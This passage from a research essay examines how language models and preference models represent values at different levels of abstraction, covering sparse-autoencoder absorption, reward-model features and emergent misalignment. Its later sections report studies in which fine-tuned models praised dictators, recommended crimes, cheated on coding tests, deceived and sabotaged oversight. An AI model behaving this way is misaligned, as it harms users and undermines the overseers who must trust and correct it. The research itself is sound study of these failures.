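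The penalty on feature activity causes this. Suppose a model represents honesty by a direction $h$ and the specifics of disclosing a fault by a direction $d$, where $h$ and $d$ are orthogonal unit vectors. When someone discloses a gearbox fault, the activation is $h + d$. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction uses both at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. An autoencoder with a feature along $h + d$ needs only that feature, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the second, which has lower total activity. The honesty feature then activates for honesty except when someone discloses a fault.

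Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in artificial data in which a broad feature was present in 25 per cent of cases and a narrower one in 5 per cent, always together with the broad one. At these frequencies, absorption lowers the average activity in the honesty example from 0.30 to 0.27. The reduction is larger if every honest text belongs to one of five equally common kinds. Five narrow features that each include $h$ then lower the average activity from 0.50 to 0.35, and the honesty feature disappears even though the model still represents honesty exactly as before.

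Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and it was more common in those with more features or sparser activity. No autoencoder feature identified initial letters as well as an ordinary linear probe did. These spelling tests do not measure how much absorption affects values, but the argument applies to any hierarchy in which the narrow case implies the broad one. Someone who counted features in a large autoencoder might therefore report that a model represents values mainly as narrow concepts, when the autoencoder produced that pattern. Absorption would also leave gaps in any monitoring that relied on an honesty feature.

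This objection does not invalidate the results in *Steering Geometry*. The method that gave the best circle in Qwen uses an autoencoder, but CAA, which does not, did nearly as well in Qwen and better in Llama.

### Autoencoders with several levels

Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep broad and narrow features in one autoencoder. Their design, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains dictionaries of increasing size at the same time. The first few features have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger set that includes them has to do so, and so on:

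$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. Consider a first dictionary with room for honesty but not for disclosing faults. On the gearbox disclosure, its squared error is 1 if the honesty feature is active and 2 if it is silent. Leaving a gap in the broad feature now has a cost, which it did not have in an ordinary autoencoder.

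On artificial data with a known hierarchy, this design recovered the broad features where an ordinary autoencoder absorbed them. In a small model trained on children's stories, absorption appeared as ordinary autoencoders grew. One with 300 features had a feature for female words, including the name Lily, but in one with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. On Gemma 2 2B, the nested design reduced absorption and made it easier to find and remove particular concepts, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the design is still not guaranteed to learn the same features from one training run to the next.

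Other designs impose the hierarchy more strictly. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives each broad feature, such as "dog", its own small autoencoder for narrower features, such as breeds. In *Digging Deeper* (2026), a narrow feature can contribute only while its parent is active. These designs will produce parents and children from any activations, so a given parent is not necessarily the broader concept. Cao and Thai (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that some child features are active only when their supposed parents are, even though the two are unrelated in meaning. For example, if every text that disclosed a fault also happened to be polite, politeness would be mistaken for the parent of disclosure. Cao and Thai therefore add a condition on how the two features work together to reconstruct the activation.

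Even a correct hierarchy would not identify a privileged level. WordNet contains "animal", "dog" and "beagle", but you can't tell from its structure that people usually say "dog". In the nested design, the researcher also chooses the dictionary sizes, so the number of features at each level reflects that choice.

### An experiment that would compare levels

None of these studies compared broad, middle and narrow value concepts on equal terms. An experiment that did so would need a hierarchy of value concepts supplied by participants rather than by the experimenter. Rifkin's participants supplied the categories for events, and others could do the same for praiseworthy acts. The experiment would also need many pairs of short stories. The two stories in each pair would have the same subject and nearly the same words, but a person would act well in one and badly in the other. The stories should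 avoid words such as "honest" and "good", so that a probe cannot simply detect those words.

The researcher would then find one direction each for disclosing faults, honesty and goodness, using the same number of stories and the same number of kinds of case for each. The disclosure stories might involve cars, houses and medicines. The honesty stories would involve disclosing faults, admitting mistakes and crediting sources, and the goodness stories would involve honesty, kindness and fairness.

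A direction should work on new cases of its own category and fail on neighbouring categories. If only the first test were used, a narrow category would nearly always win, as it does on category validity. The table uses invented figures to show what a privileged middle level might look like. Each figure is how often a direction picks the better story of a pair, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Direction | New cases in its category | Neighbouring category | Difference |
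|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disclosing faults | 95% | 88% (admitting mistakes) | 7 points |
| Honesty | 90% | 62% (kindness) | 28 points |
| Goodness | 76% | 56% (skill) | 20 points |

Here the direction for disclosing faults is mostly a direction for honesty, and the direction for goodness covers its own category poorly. Honesty best meets the two requirements together, as "dog" does. With other figures, goodness or disclosure could score highest, or there could be no clear difference. A level scores higher when its neighbours are less similar to it, so the neighbours have to come from the same human hierarchy, and the researcher should average over all of them.

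Several checks would make a result more convincing:

- Include stories in which the levels disagree, such as a cruel truth or a kind lie. Without them, a direction for goodness could pass as one for honesty.
- Steer with each direction as well, to see whether behaviour changes in the same pattern.
- Add a rung, such as honesty in trade, and repeat the test. If the best level is always the middle of whatever list the experimenter supplies, it is a product of the list.
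- Compare only thick concepts in one version, to keep breadth apart from thickness.
- Run the whole procedure on animals and on artificial data with a known answer. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) uses data of this sort, with a hierarchy built into the data and not into the autoencoder that has to find it.

The experiment would be most useful on one model before and after instruction tuning. In Qwen3.5-9B, tuning weakened the match with both the circle and the hierarchy. This might mean that the model's value concepts became less orderly, or only that they now follow a different order from Schwartz's. The same two correlations could also fall if tuning moved the best level of abstraction from goodness to honesty, or from honesty to particular acts, but they couldn't show that this was the cause.

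## What preference models encode

A preference model's only output is a single score, which suggests a quick answer to the question of levels:

1. The score can rank any two responses to a prompt, whatever is good or bad about them.
2. The only value concept broad enough to cover all those differences is "better", which is at the superordinate level.
3. A preference model therefore represents values at the superordinate level.

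A preference model's single score does not show what the network uses to compute it. In the usual design, the score is a weighted sum, $r = \sum_i w_i h_i$, where the $h_i$ are the several thousand numbers in the final activation and the $w_i$ are the weights of the output layer. The weights define a single direction for "better", but developers build such a direction into every preference model. The numbers in the sum could represent honesty, kindness, discussion of gearboxes, or nothing that people have a name for.

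A preference model outputs a single number even when its training covers only one narrow value. If raters always pick the advertisement that mentions a gearbox fault, the number means little more than "likely to mention the fault".

### When honesty and kindness conflict

Suppose a writer shows a chatbot their weak first novel and asks for an opinion. In one conversation, the writer is about to pay for 500 printed copies. In the other, the copies have arrived and the writer will read from one at a family party that evening. The table gives invented honesty and kindness scores for four replies. Raters count honesty double before the printing and kindness double before the party, while a general "good" feature adds the two scores.

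| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | General feature | Raters, before printing | Raters, before party |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tactful criticism | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Blunt criticism | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Vague praise | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Unfair sneer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Each conversation has four replies, which make six pairs. Across the two conversations, the general feature ranks 11 of the 12 pairs as the raters do. Its one mistake is to rank vague praise above blunt criticism before the printing. Giving honesty more weight within the feature would correct that pair, but the feature would then rank the same two replies wrongly before the party.

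A feature that took the situation into account could rank every pair correctly, but to do so for new cases, the network would have to separate honesty from kindness somewhere before the final sum. Comparisons are therefore most revealing when two values conflict and their relative importance depends on the situation. Ordinary accuracy figures can easily hide a failure on such comparisons. In this example, a model with no separate concepts of honesty and kindness would still be right 92 per cent of the time.

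### Features behind the score

In SARM, the preference model with a built-in sparse autoencoder, the terms of the sum are directly readable. Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a language model's activations at the ends of sentences in web text, hoping to capture the meaning of whole sentences. They then froze the autoencoder's encoder and trained the layers below it, along with one weight per feature, on ordinary comparisons. The version built on Llama 3 8B has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

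GPT-4o labelled the features based on the texts that activated them. The next table lists nine of the ten features that Zhang and colleagues describe, with a rough placement based only on the labels.

| Label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | Possible level |
|---|---:|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 | None (a topic) |
| General advice | +7.6 | None (a type of response) |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 | Superordinate |
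| Guidance and support | +3.6 | Middle |
| Instructions for illegal acts | −5.5 | Subordinate |
| Violence and crime | −5.8 | Middle |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | Middle |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | Superordinate or middle |
| Risk-taking in crime, and its consequences | −8.9 | None (a topic) |

The score evidently draws on features that vary widely in breadth, including some that are not values. But ten chosen examples can't show which level of abstraction is most common, and the feature labels may be misleading. For example, the "ethical considerations" feature was also active on an invitation to ask further questions, and the "derogatory and offensive" feature was also active on advice to live frugally and use aliases.

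Changing a feature's weight gives better evidence of how broad the feature is. Zhang and colleagues found the feature most associated with good answers to safety questions and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose, while the scores of bad answers to those questions, and of all answers on other subjects, hardly changed. A feature for goodness in general should also have raised the scores of good answers about mathematics and facts, so this one is narrower, though the researchers had selected it for its connection with safety.

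Computing the preference score from sparse features did not make it less accurate. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of preference models, while a conventional model from the developer of SARM's training data scored 71.8. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered SARM's result to 68.4, so the features learned from web text helped.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) left the language model unchanged. They counted how often each autoencoder feature was active on preferred and rejected answers, and kept the 128 features most associated with each. They then measured how far an answer's activation points along the directions of these 256 features, and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score. The accuracy with Gemma 2 9B was as follows.

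| Input to the small network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

Random directions separated good answers from bad nearly as accurately as the selected features did, so the information needed to tell them apart must be spread widely through the activations. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features are the ones that matter. When Liu and colleagues used the scores to filter training data for a chatbot, the selected features worked slightly better than the whole activation.

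For truthfulness, Liu and colleagues report four leading features, labeled untrue remarks, joking or fooling, negation or disagreement, and concluding statements. Untrue remarks are close to the middle level of the honesty ladder, and fooling people is somewhat narrower. Negation and concluding statements are features of wording. They may predict truthfulness in this dataset because its questions invite common misconceptions, which a true answer often has to deny. Separate versions of the model learned truthfulness and safety from separate datasets, so each version's single score concerns one fairly specific value, below the superordinate level.

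### Attributes chosen in advance

Developers can also force the score to pass through values at a chosen level. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, trained a model to estimate ten attributes of a response: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. A second component reads only the prompt and decides how much each attribute should count. For prompt $x$ and response $y$, the score is

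$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y),$$

where $c_k$ is the estimate for an attribute and $w_k$ its weight. Because the weights depend on the prompt, a model of this kind could value honesty more before the novel goes to the printer and kindness more before the party.

Kindness is not one of the ten attributes, so it could affect the score only through another attribute, such as helpfulness, whose name would then be misleading. The attributes are also of different types. Honesty is a value, verbosity is a property of style, and correctness is largely a means to helpfulness.

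This lets developers see why one response scored higher than another and correct a weight that looks wrong, but it requires up to ten extra judgements for each comparison. Laguna and colleagues reduced this work by requesting the labels expected to be most informative. The model's estimates of the attributes improved faster than with randomly chosen labels, but its accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same. Apparently, the model could predict preferences about as well even when its attributes matched their names less closely.

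Whether the bottleneck reduces accuracy is still unknown. GPT-4o supplied the attribute ratings, and the researchers calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of those ratings, so middle-level attributes were bound to explain the preferences. There was also no ordinary preference model for comparison. A real test would use people's own overall choices, including choices made for reasons not on the attribute list.

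### Values inherited from pretraining

Which answers a preference model scores highly also depends on the language model it is built on. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues used ten preference models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". When the same developer used the same comparisons to train a model built on Llama, Meta's open language model, variations of "freedom" scored highest.

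Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured this difference with lists of words for agency (achieving one's own goals) and communion (forming and keeping relationships). Across 27 wordings of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models. The order reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones.

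The results for moral foundations were less orderly. Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher as answers about the greatest thing than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed for answers about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the models that ranked the words higher as the greatest thing also ranked them higher as the worst. This looks more like a preference for certain words than a judgement about what they stand for.

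To isolate the effect of the base model, researchers trained preference models on small versions of Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. In further runs, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then models built on Qwen differed from the other two. Another team's models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

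The base models favoured the same words before any preference training. These results fit Anguita and colleagues' theory that fine-tuning tends to reuse features that pretraining has already made strong. Comparisons between chatbot answers probably contain little information about whether freedom is greater than love, so the base model's leaning remains after preference training.

Agency and communion are broad categories, but they come from the researchers' word lists. Christian and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned base models without those lists, by finding the answers whose probability differed most between them. The largest difference in Llama's favour was for "Freedom", and the largest in Gemma's favour, apart from a formatting mark, was for "Love". Both are single values, narrower than agency or communion. But the question called for a one-word answer, which left no room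 for a particular act.

### Length, formatting and familiar words

Some features that raise a preference model's score, such as length, don't belong in the hierarchy of values. A longer answer may be more thorough, but length is not a value in the way honesty is. RM-Bench, a test of preference models, separates style from correctness by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one and varying their style. In easy pairs, the correct answer is more detailed and better formatted. In normal pairs, the styles match, and in hard pairs, the incorrect answer has the more impressive style.

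*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on easy pairs, where style favors the right answer, and on hard pairs, where it favors the wrong one. If correctness and style each contribute a fixed amount to the difference between two scores, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of both amounts from these accuracies. The log-odds of a right choice are the correctness amount plus the style amount for easy pairs, and the correctness amount minus the style amount for hard pairs.

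| Preference model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness | Style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork, on Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3% | 75.8% | 52.6% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| GRM, on Llama 3.2 3B | 90.8% | 75.9% | 49.4% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Unified Feedback, on Mistral 7B | 87.1% | 67.3% | 35.3% | 0.7 | 1.3 |

For Skywork, the estimate predicts 75 per cent accuracy when the styles match, close to the measured 76. Style counts for about as much as correctness in the first two models and nearly twice as much in the third, which usually prefers the wrong answer in hard pairs. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models which output only a score often become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format changes. Dependence on cues such as style would help explain this.

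Single words act as cues too. The 2025 study of one-word answers found that preference models overvalue common words. One model's lowest-scoring words included "killers" and "massacres", but also "pathologist" and an ordinary plural for Black people. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may have taught models to penalise mentions of groups that are often targets of abuse. The model would then be reacting to the contexts in which a word often appears, regardless of what the answer says about the group.

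Cues such as answer length complicate any comparison of levels of abstraction, because a direction that seems to represent general goodness might partly represent length. Researchers would need to match answers for length as well as allow for word frequency.

### Scoring against written criteria

A model can judge answers against a written standard instead of learning what "better" means from comparisons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such standards to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, could give each answer a single rating from 1 to 10, check it against four general criteria (that it is correct, complete, concise and useful), or use a rubric written for that question. One such rubric required the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

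These methods roughly correspond to the three levels, and the most specific one did best. However, most of the rubrics came from a model that had been given a good reference answer, which might explain their advantage. A further experiment on medical conversations lets us separate the effect of specificity from that of the reference answer. The table shows the trained model's scores on HealthBench, a test that grades answers against criteria written by physicians.

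| Judge's instructions | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Give one overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Use a rubric for this question | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Rubrics raised scores by 8.1 points without a reference answer and by 4.2 points with one. The gain doesn't come mainly from having a stronger model write the rubrics either, since rubrics from a model as small as the one being trained still gave a score of 31.9 per cent. But HealthBench also grades with criteria specific to each conversation, so it tests the skill that the rubrics were used to train. The best rubric method beat a single overall rating by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on HealthBench, but by at most 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test.

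The four general criteria also had a disadvantage unrelated to their level of abstraction. They counted equally and the judge answered only yes or no to each, so an answer could receive only five different scores. The training method learns from differences among 16 answers to the same question, and many of those answers must have tied. A fair test would give each level the same number of criteria and equally fine scores. Even that test would show only which instructions help a judge most, and the judge may represent values at a different level. Most of the criteria also concern medical or scientific facts and have little to do with honesty or kindness.

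Yu and colleagues trained a model, RewardAnything, to follow any standard stated in ordinary language. It reads the standard, the prompt and a set of responses, writes out its reasoning, and then scores each response. On 50 standards not seen in training, it ranked pairs of responses correctly 81.9 per cent of the time, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5 per cent. Those standards are sorted by subject, such as tone or structure, so the results do not compare levels of abstraction.

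A smaller experiment on the hard pairs of RM-Bench tested this more directly by varying the wording of the standard. One version said only "Good responses are preferred", and another said "Good responses should be accurate and detailed". A longer version put correctness first and stated that a correct, concise answer always beats an incorrect, detailed one. The longest version worked best, and the "accurate and detailed" version sometimes did worse than the one that said only "Good responses are preferred".

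The middle level does worse than both of its neighbours, but the versions differ more in the content of their advice and the order of their priorities than in the breadth of their values. The word "detailed" favours the wrong answer in every hard pair, whereas the longest version practically gives the solution to the test. When Yu and colleagues told the model to consider only correctness, a single and fairly broad aim, its accuracy was 82.5 per cent. A comparison of levels would need standards that favour the same answer in every pair and differ only in breadth, such as "good", "accurate" and "gets the arithmetic right".

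### Why accuracy does not identify a level

None of these systems shows that learned models tend toward a particular level of abstraction. The designers chose the ten attributes in the concept bottleneck, the separate datasets behind SparseRM, and the breadth of the written criteria. SARM comes closest to leaving the level open, because its features came from web text without a list of values.

Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller SARM with autoencoders of five sizes, from 24,576 to 98,304 features. Its score on RewardBench 2 stayed between 62.5 and 63.9, with no steady trend. Larger autoencoders tend to divide broad features into narrower ones, so if one level of abstraction worked much better than the others, one size might have scored higher. But they did not measure how broad the features were at each size, so this is only weak evidence against a favoured level.

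Accuracy might not change, because a weighted sum can rebuild a broad value from its narrower kinds. Equal weights on disclosing faults, admitting mistakes and crediting sources can produce the same scores as one weight on honesty. The two models would agree on every comparison of such acts, but they could respond differently to new feedback. If a correction about car faults changed the single honesty weight, it would also change the scores of answers with invented references, while a model with separate weights could keep those scores the same.

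## When feedback on specific cases spreads to general traits

Correcting a model's answer about a gearbox fault could teach it something about cars, honesty or good conduct in general. How far a learner should generalize from its examples depends on what it assumes about them. Psychologists studying how people learn words developed one precise account of this.

### How widely a learner should generalize

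A child who hears the word "fep" while looking at a Dalmatian can't tell from that one example whether it means Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the learner gives each possible meaning a prior probability and multiplies it by the likelihood of the examples. If the examples are random draws from the true meaning $h$, which covers $|h|$ cases, the likelihood of $n$ examples is

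$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

for any meaning that fits them all, and zero for the rest. Smaller categories therefore gain on larger ones with every example that fits both.

The same calculation applies to a rater's approval. Suppose there are 50 good acts, including 10 honest ones, and 2 of those 10 are ways of disclosing a fault. If the learner starts with equal priors, its beliefs change as follows.

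| What the rater approves of | Cases | After one disclosure | After three disclosures | After three varied honest acts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Disclosing faults | 2 | 80.6% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Honesty | 10 | 16.1% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Goodness | 50 | 3.2% | under 0.1% | 0.8% |

The second and third disclosures are consistent with the rater approving of honesty. But if the rater approved of all honest acts, it would be a strange coincidence for every example to be a disclosure.

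Adults generalize words in much this way. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students one or three labelled pictures and asked them to pick out other things with the same name. After one Dalmatian, the students chose 96 per cent of the other Dalmatians, 76 per cent of the other dogs and 9 per cent of the other animals. After three Dalmatians, the figures were 95, 16 and 1 per cent. After three different kinds of dog, the students chose 91 per cent of the other dogs, up from 76 per cent after one Dalmatian, but only 4 per cent of the other animals.

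With equal priors, the calculation above predicts that students would choose 19 per cent of the other dogs after one example, but they chose 76 per cent. Xu and Tenenbaum attribute the difference to unequal priors, because people expect words to name distinctive clusters such as dogs. With the three sizes in the table, priors of 4, 57 and 39 per cent reproduce the students' choices after one example. The same priors predict 10 per cent for other dogs after three Dalmatians, not far from the 16 per cent observed. The sizes are invented, so the match is partly luck. But the calculation shows that a privileged level, in this theory, is one with a higher prior, which a few narrow examples can outweigh.

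A learner of this kind should generalize narrowly from narrow examples. Each additional example of disclosure multiplies the odds favoring "disclosing faults" over "goodness" by 25, and fine-tuning often uses thousands of examples.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly harmful or malicious.

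The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count.

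Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code paired with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it. Nadaf did not find this difference when repeating the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. The first training step did shift probability toward misaligned answers slightly more for the insecure version.

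The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science, with 6,000 requests for each. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

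Wang and colleagues found the same thing with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. This is closer to training with a preference model, because the feedback on each answer is a single number. A number carries far less information than a written example of bad advice, but it was enough to produce broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training acts on a representation the model already has.

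### Characters learned from text

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation by training a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and comparing how active its features were before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

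Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text by many kinds of speaker. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the features for speakers who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more probable. Those speakers also discuss other subjects in the pretraining text, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. To trace the features' likely origins, the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with them and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

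Nadaf looked for such a representation before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same response twice, first after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after one that described the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The sets of directions found this way largely overlapped across four unrelated subjects, one of which was code. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

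This is strong evidence that directions present before training can carry the broad change. It does not show that the broad change is separate from the narrow one, because the model without these directions also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Removing the directions after training was less effective, eliminating only about a third of the misalignment.

### Why the broad change might be easier to learn

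Many different changes to a model's weights would fit a set of bad financial advice, including some that affect only financial answers. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. They compare the two for efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the model greatly reduces the training error, and stable if it still works after a small disturbance.

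A simple linear model shows how efficiency can favour breadth. Suppose each piece of bad financial advice activates a feature for reckless advice of any kind at strength 3, and a feature for reckless financial advice at strength 1. Training has to raise an output by 3, so the new weights $w_g$ on the general feature and $w_n$ on the narrow one must satisfy

$$3w_g + w_n = 3.$$

To supply the required 3 alone, the narrow feature would need a weight of 3, and the general feature a weight of only 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the combination with the smallest sum of squares, $w_g = 0.9$ and $w_n = 0.3$. The general feature then supplies 2.7 of the 3. A medical question that activates the general feature just as strongly would get 90 per cent of the effect, even though the training data contained nothing about medicine. Anguita and colleagues' theory of fine-tuning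 similarly predicts that training will reuse whatever pretraining has made strong.

Attempts to find a narrow solution by ordinary fine-tuning have not succeeded so far. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour elsewhere at the same or a lower training loss. They tested only one model and dataset, so a narrow solution may be easier to reach in other ways.

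Nadaf found that moving the weights along the directions relevant to the broad change raised the loss about seven times as steeply as moving them along random ones. This contradicts the explanation that the broad change is easy because it hardly affects the model's ordinary predictions, so pretraining never fixed it in place.

### Bad in general, a type of character, or one vice

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on different data increased different kinds of bad behaviour, which suggests that it does not simply move a model along a single direction from good to bad. Their code models were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while the advice models tended to give harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

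The models' self-descriptions vary too. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of harmful data. They then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
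|---|---:|---:|
| Risky finance, extreme sports, bad medicine | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The model trained on bad security advice was at least as harmful as those in the first row, yet it always chose the description of an aligned system. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model. Either can therefore change without the other, which would not be possible if both depended on a single direction for "bad".

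In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests. The models answered harmless questions in harmful ways, but they showed no strong increase in compliance with the harmful requests. A general loss of goodness should have affected both kinds of response.

A type of character fits these results better than the concept "bad", but it has no clear place in a hierarchy of values. A villain in a novel may be cruel, deceitful and hungry for power, while a sarcastic adviser may be none of these and still recommend something dangerous. Each type combines traits that tend to occur together in text. Landy and Bartels suspected that people do something similar when they predict an offender's next act from a type such as "bully". So a model could generalize widely by relying on a type of character, without having a general concept of wrongdoing.

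The best hint of a vice at a middle level of abstraction comes from a different experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which models learned to cheat on real coding problems. These models gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but they became more deceptive, invented more facts and sabotaged oversight more often. All of these are roughly forms of dishonesty. The change spread beyond cheating at code but apparently did not extend to malice, though Wang and colleagues present this as an early study.

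Most of the other datasets cannot be used to distinguish between levels, because their examples are bad in several ways at once. Wrong medical advice, for example, is false, dangerous and often careless. To separate the levels, researchers could train one model on harmless lies and another on true but cruel remarks about the same subjects, then test both models for dishonesty and cruelty on new subjects. If each model mainly developed the vice it was trained on, the change would be at the middle level. If training on either vice increased both equally, the change would be broader.

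### How even is the spread?

In models with "broad misalignment", the rate of misaligned answers varies a great deal from one question to the next. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that most of this variation follows ordinary similarity to the training data. They averaged the original model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts. For 822 other prompts, they measured the distance from that average and, after fine-tuning, how harmful the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

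The correlation looks stronger than it would for single prompts because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and reported the best layer of each model. But the relation is unlikely to be an accident of the prompts, since it appeared in many layers and was almost absent before fine-tuning (−0.07). For the three advice datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, so part of the apparent effect of distance may come from how much room a question leaves for a harmful answer.

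Changing the format of the training data also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Such changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent.

Li and colleagues also challenged the idea that all such models share one direction for misalignment. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, whereas removing the code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. These results are compatible with Nadaf's finding that three fine-tuned models changed in nearly the same direction, because those models had learned from medical,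 financial and sports advice, which Li and colleagues also found to be alike.

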